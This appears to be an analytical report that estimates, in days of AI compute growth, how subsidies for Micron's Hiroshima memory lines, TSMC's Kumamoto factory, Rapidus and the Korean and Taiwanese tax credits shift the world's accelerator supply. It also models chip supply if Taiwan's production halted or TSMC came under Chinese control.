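At the starting volume, a full year of accelerators in 2030 would be 5.1 million H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the stock. The earlier additionality range for that period, −100% to +40%, gives anything from a four-day delay to a gain of one or two days, with a central estimate of no change.

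### Micron's memory lines in Hiroshima

Japan's 500 billion yen award to Micron pays for DRAM lines with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month, and Micron should ship the first chips in mid-2028. At the standard HBM footprint Epoch AI uses, 11 by 11 millimetres, a wafer holds about 500 memory dies. A B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks of twelve dies, or 3 gigabytes per die. If 60% of the dies survive testing and stacking (an assumption, since the makers keep their yields private), a wafer supplies 900 gigabytes, enough for about three B300s after packaging losses.

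If Micron used all 480,000 wafers a year for HBM, it could supply 1.4 million accelerators, slightly more than the 1.2 million that Kumamoto's logic wafers could supply. Accelerators need nearly six DRAM wafers for each logic wafer, so a memory factory has to be much larger than a logic factory to support the same number of accelerators.

Even if logic and HBM are both scarce, the two factories together make about 1.2 million accelerators possible, not the 2.6 million that adding their outputs would give.

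The new lines would make memory for 10.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, or 1.2% of the stock, if HBM is the scarce input, Micron uses half its wafers for HBM, and each accelerator again counts as six H100-equivalents. With additionality of 10–20%, the subsidy would bring the stock forward by about a day, or a day and a half at most. The estimate also assumes that all 40,000 wafers are new capacity rather than upgrades of older lines.

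### Tax credits could add more than any single factory

South Korea's tax credit applies to every new memory line at Samsung and SK Hynix, so it could have a larger effect than any one grant. If the two companies supply 80% of the world's HBM and 10% of their output exists because of the credit, the credit raises world HBM supply by about 8.7%. If HBM were the only limit on AI compute, that increase would equal 33 days of growth on the faster path and 54 days on the slower one.

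TSMC would have to supply the logic for those extra accelerators. If companies respond weakly to lower costs, Taiwan's 5% equipment credit might account for about 2.5% of TSMC's capacity. TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge logic, so the credit would add about 2.3% to world supply. If logic limits accelerator production, the gain is one to two weeks, whatever happens in South Korea.

These figures are less certain than those for Kumamoto because they rest on guesses about how strongly chipmakers respond to lower costs. Because of the 2026 cleanroom shortage, the credits can have had little effect on the chips that companies will buy before 2028. The shift should apply mainly to capacity planned after the higher credits took effect and opening from about 2028.

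### Is the money too late?

Some critics argue that chip subsidies come too late to affect an AI takeoff that begins soon. A factory approved now will not make chips until around 2029, so a takeoff before 2028 would have to use chips from factories that already exist or are nearly finished.

The schedules support the critics on the newest subsidies, since none of the three Japanese projects above will ship chips for accelerators before mid-2028.

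Older subsidies are a partial exception. The EUV-based DRAM lines that Japan agreed to subsidise for Micron in 2023 were due to start shipping around the beginning of 2026. If Micron used half of the lines' 40,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2026 and 2027, it could supply memory for about 1.4 million B300s, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents. That is 2.6% of the stock of AI compute expected at the end of 2027. Even if 20% of that supply existed only because of the subsidy, the stock would reach its expected level only two days earlier. The critics are therefore nearly right about a takeoff before 2028, even for a well-timed subsidy.

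The argument is weaker if takeoff starts soon but lasts several years. If it began in 2027 and took five years, as in Davidson's best guess, Kumamoto would be running for roughly the last three of them.

With slower timelines, a lasting increase in the growth rate would matter more than a single factory. If growth rises from g₁ to g₂ and stays there for T years, the shift is

time shift in years = T × ln(g₂ ÷ g₁) ÷ ln(g₁)

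If the number of AI chips grew 1.27-fold a year instead of 1.25-fold, and better chips still multiplied compute by 1.35 a year, the world's compute would be 55 days ahead of the slower path after five years and 111 days ahead after ten. Kumamoto's share of the world's sales shrinks over the same period, and its 7.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 0.1% of sales in 2035 if the slower path continued.

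If the world's output of leading-edge wafers grew 25% a year, Kumamoto would need to make 18,000 wafers a month by 2034 and 56,000 by 2039 to keep its share. The largest capacity yet approved for the site is 15,000 a month. Raising the growth rate would take a continuing programme that also expands the slowest-growing inputs, such as EUV machines, electricity and trained engineers.

Critics also argue that if AI develops slowly, the countries that use AI best will gain more than the countries that make the chips. The record so far fits this, as Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, although Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips. Extra output from Kumamoto would mostly be sold on the same world market. Japan would get the factory jobs and a more secure local supply, but the two or three days would benefit whichever companies bought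 the accelerators.

### If Taiwan's factories stopped

The calculations so far assume that Taiwan keeps producing chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity is there, so an earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop most of the world's accelerator production.

Published scenarios for a conflict over Taiwan mostly estimate the damage to the wider economy. The bank MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) estimates that a blockade would cost $5 trillion, or 5% of world GDP, and a war $10 trillion, or 10%. Both figures are relative to the pre-crisis trend and include losses from broken chip supply chains, lost shipping, sanctions and tariffs, cyberattacks and falling financial markets. We therefore can't use them to work out how many accelerators the rest of the world could make. But losses this large suggest that demand would fall too, since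 companies in a deep recession would buy fewer AI chips.

TSMC's foreign factories would help more in 2030 than in 2026. According to TrendForce, Taiwan's economy ministry expects 85% of production below 5 nanometres to be in Taiwan and 15% in the United States in 2030, shifting to about 80% and 20% by 2036. The forecast seems to cover only TSMC, because it leaves no share for Samsung. Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin said that Kumamoto would raise the foreign share by only one or two percentage points. The wafer projections are similar to his estimate. TSMC would make about 6.1 million leading-edge wafers in 2030, and Kumamoto would make 72,000 of them (1.2%), or 180,000 (3%) if the factory were expanded.

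On the slower path, AI would need about 2.1 million wafers in 2030. The next table shows how much of that each group of factories could supply if it made only AI chips.

| Factories outside Taiwan | Wafers a year in 2030 | Share of AI's needs | Earliest use for accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, United States | 910,000 | 43% | At once, for designs already made there |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, first phase | 72,000 | 3% | At once, for designs already made there |
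| Samsung and Intel, South Korea and the United States | 670,000 | 32% | After a redesign, probably 18 months or more |
| Rapidus, starting volume | 72,000 | 2%, after its lower yield | After a redesign |

The figure for Samsung and Intel assumes they have the 10% of leading-edge capacity that TSMC does not. TSMC's American and Japanese factories could cover nearly half of AI's needs if they made only AI chips, because AI chips would use only about a third of the world's leading-edge wafers. Phone and computer makers would then lose their supply from those factories. Buyers of accelerators could probably outbid them, and governments might give AI or military customers priority.

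A shortage of packaging would cut actual output much further. If 90% of CoWoS capacity were still in Taiwan, accelerator production would fall below 10% of normal in the first months, however many logic wafers the Arizona factories made. Adding as much packaging capacity outside Taiwan as TSMC added in 2025, about 27,000 wafers a month, would provide roughly another 14% of what AI would need in 2030. Production might then recover to about a quarter of normal after a year, and rise further as new lines opened. But SemiAnalysis reports that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, so the new lines and the Arizona factories might have to run without the engineers who know the processes best.

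South Korea's main contribution would be memory. Samsung and SK Hynix could keep making HBM if their supplies and shipping continued, but they would have far more than the surviving packaging lines could use. Samsung can also make logic chips and do its own packaging, so it could become the largest alternative supplier once designers had adapted their chips to its process.

If Taiwan's output stopped for all of 2030 and the rest of the world made 20% of the normal global total of H100-equivalents, companies would add 80 million instead of 400 million. The stock at the end of the year would be 595 million instead of 915 million, a loss of about nine months at the slower path's rate of growth. Installed chips would keep working, so AI laboratories would keep their existing compute, but they could expand only by taking chips from other users.

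The Kumamoto factory would matter more in a year when production in Taiwan halted than in a normal one. Its 7.2 million H100-equivalents would equal about 33 days of the world's remaining production. All of its output would then count as additional, even if TSMC would otherwise have built the factory in Taiwan, provided that someone outside Taiwan could package the chips. A packaging plant in Japan could therefore be a better use of the next subsidy than a few thousand more logic wafers a month.

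Whether this insurance is worth buying depends on the probability of a halt. If the chance of a year-long halt is 2% a year, an invented figure, Kumamoto would save an average of 1,440 wafers a year. At 13% additionality, the subsidy adds 9,360 wafers in a normal year. The insurance would be worth more than this ordinary gain only if a wafer in a crisis were worth over 6.5 times its normal value. That is possible if accelerator output falls by 80–90%, though a severe recession would hold down the price.

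The crisis would also change the value of the other subsidised projects. Micron's lines in Hiroshima would help it replace memory from its factories in Taiwan, but they would add few or no accelerators because HBM would be plentiful. Rapidus could supply small customers with both logic and packaging, and it would no longer matter much that its machines might have produced more chips at TSMC's sites in Taiwan. However, Rapidus would need working SRAM and finished customer designs before the crisis began, since a new design takes a year or more.

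A change in TSMC's ownership would pose a different problem. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China's military pressure cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. A buyer backed by China's sovereign wealth fund then offers to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to and from Taiwan once the deal closes. This takeover wouldn't require destroying any factories. The $300 billion valuation is out of date, since it equals only about three years of TSMC's profit at its late-2026 rate, but the scenario doesn't depend on the exact price.

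If a sale put TSMC under Chinese control, the Kumamoto and Arizona factories would be less useful as insurance because TSMC owns most or all of them. Japan and the United States would probably intervene to stop a Chinese-controlled company from running them, but the factories would still depend on TSMC's engineers and process technology in Taiwan. The sale would not affect Rapidus, since the Japanese state holds veto rights over it and its process came from IBM.
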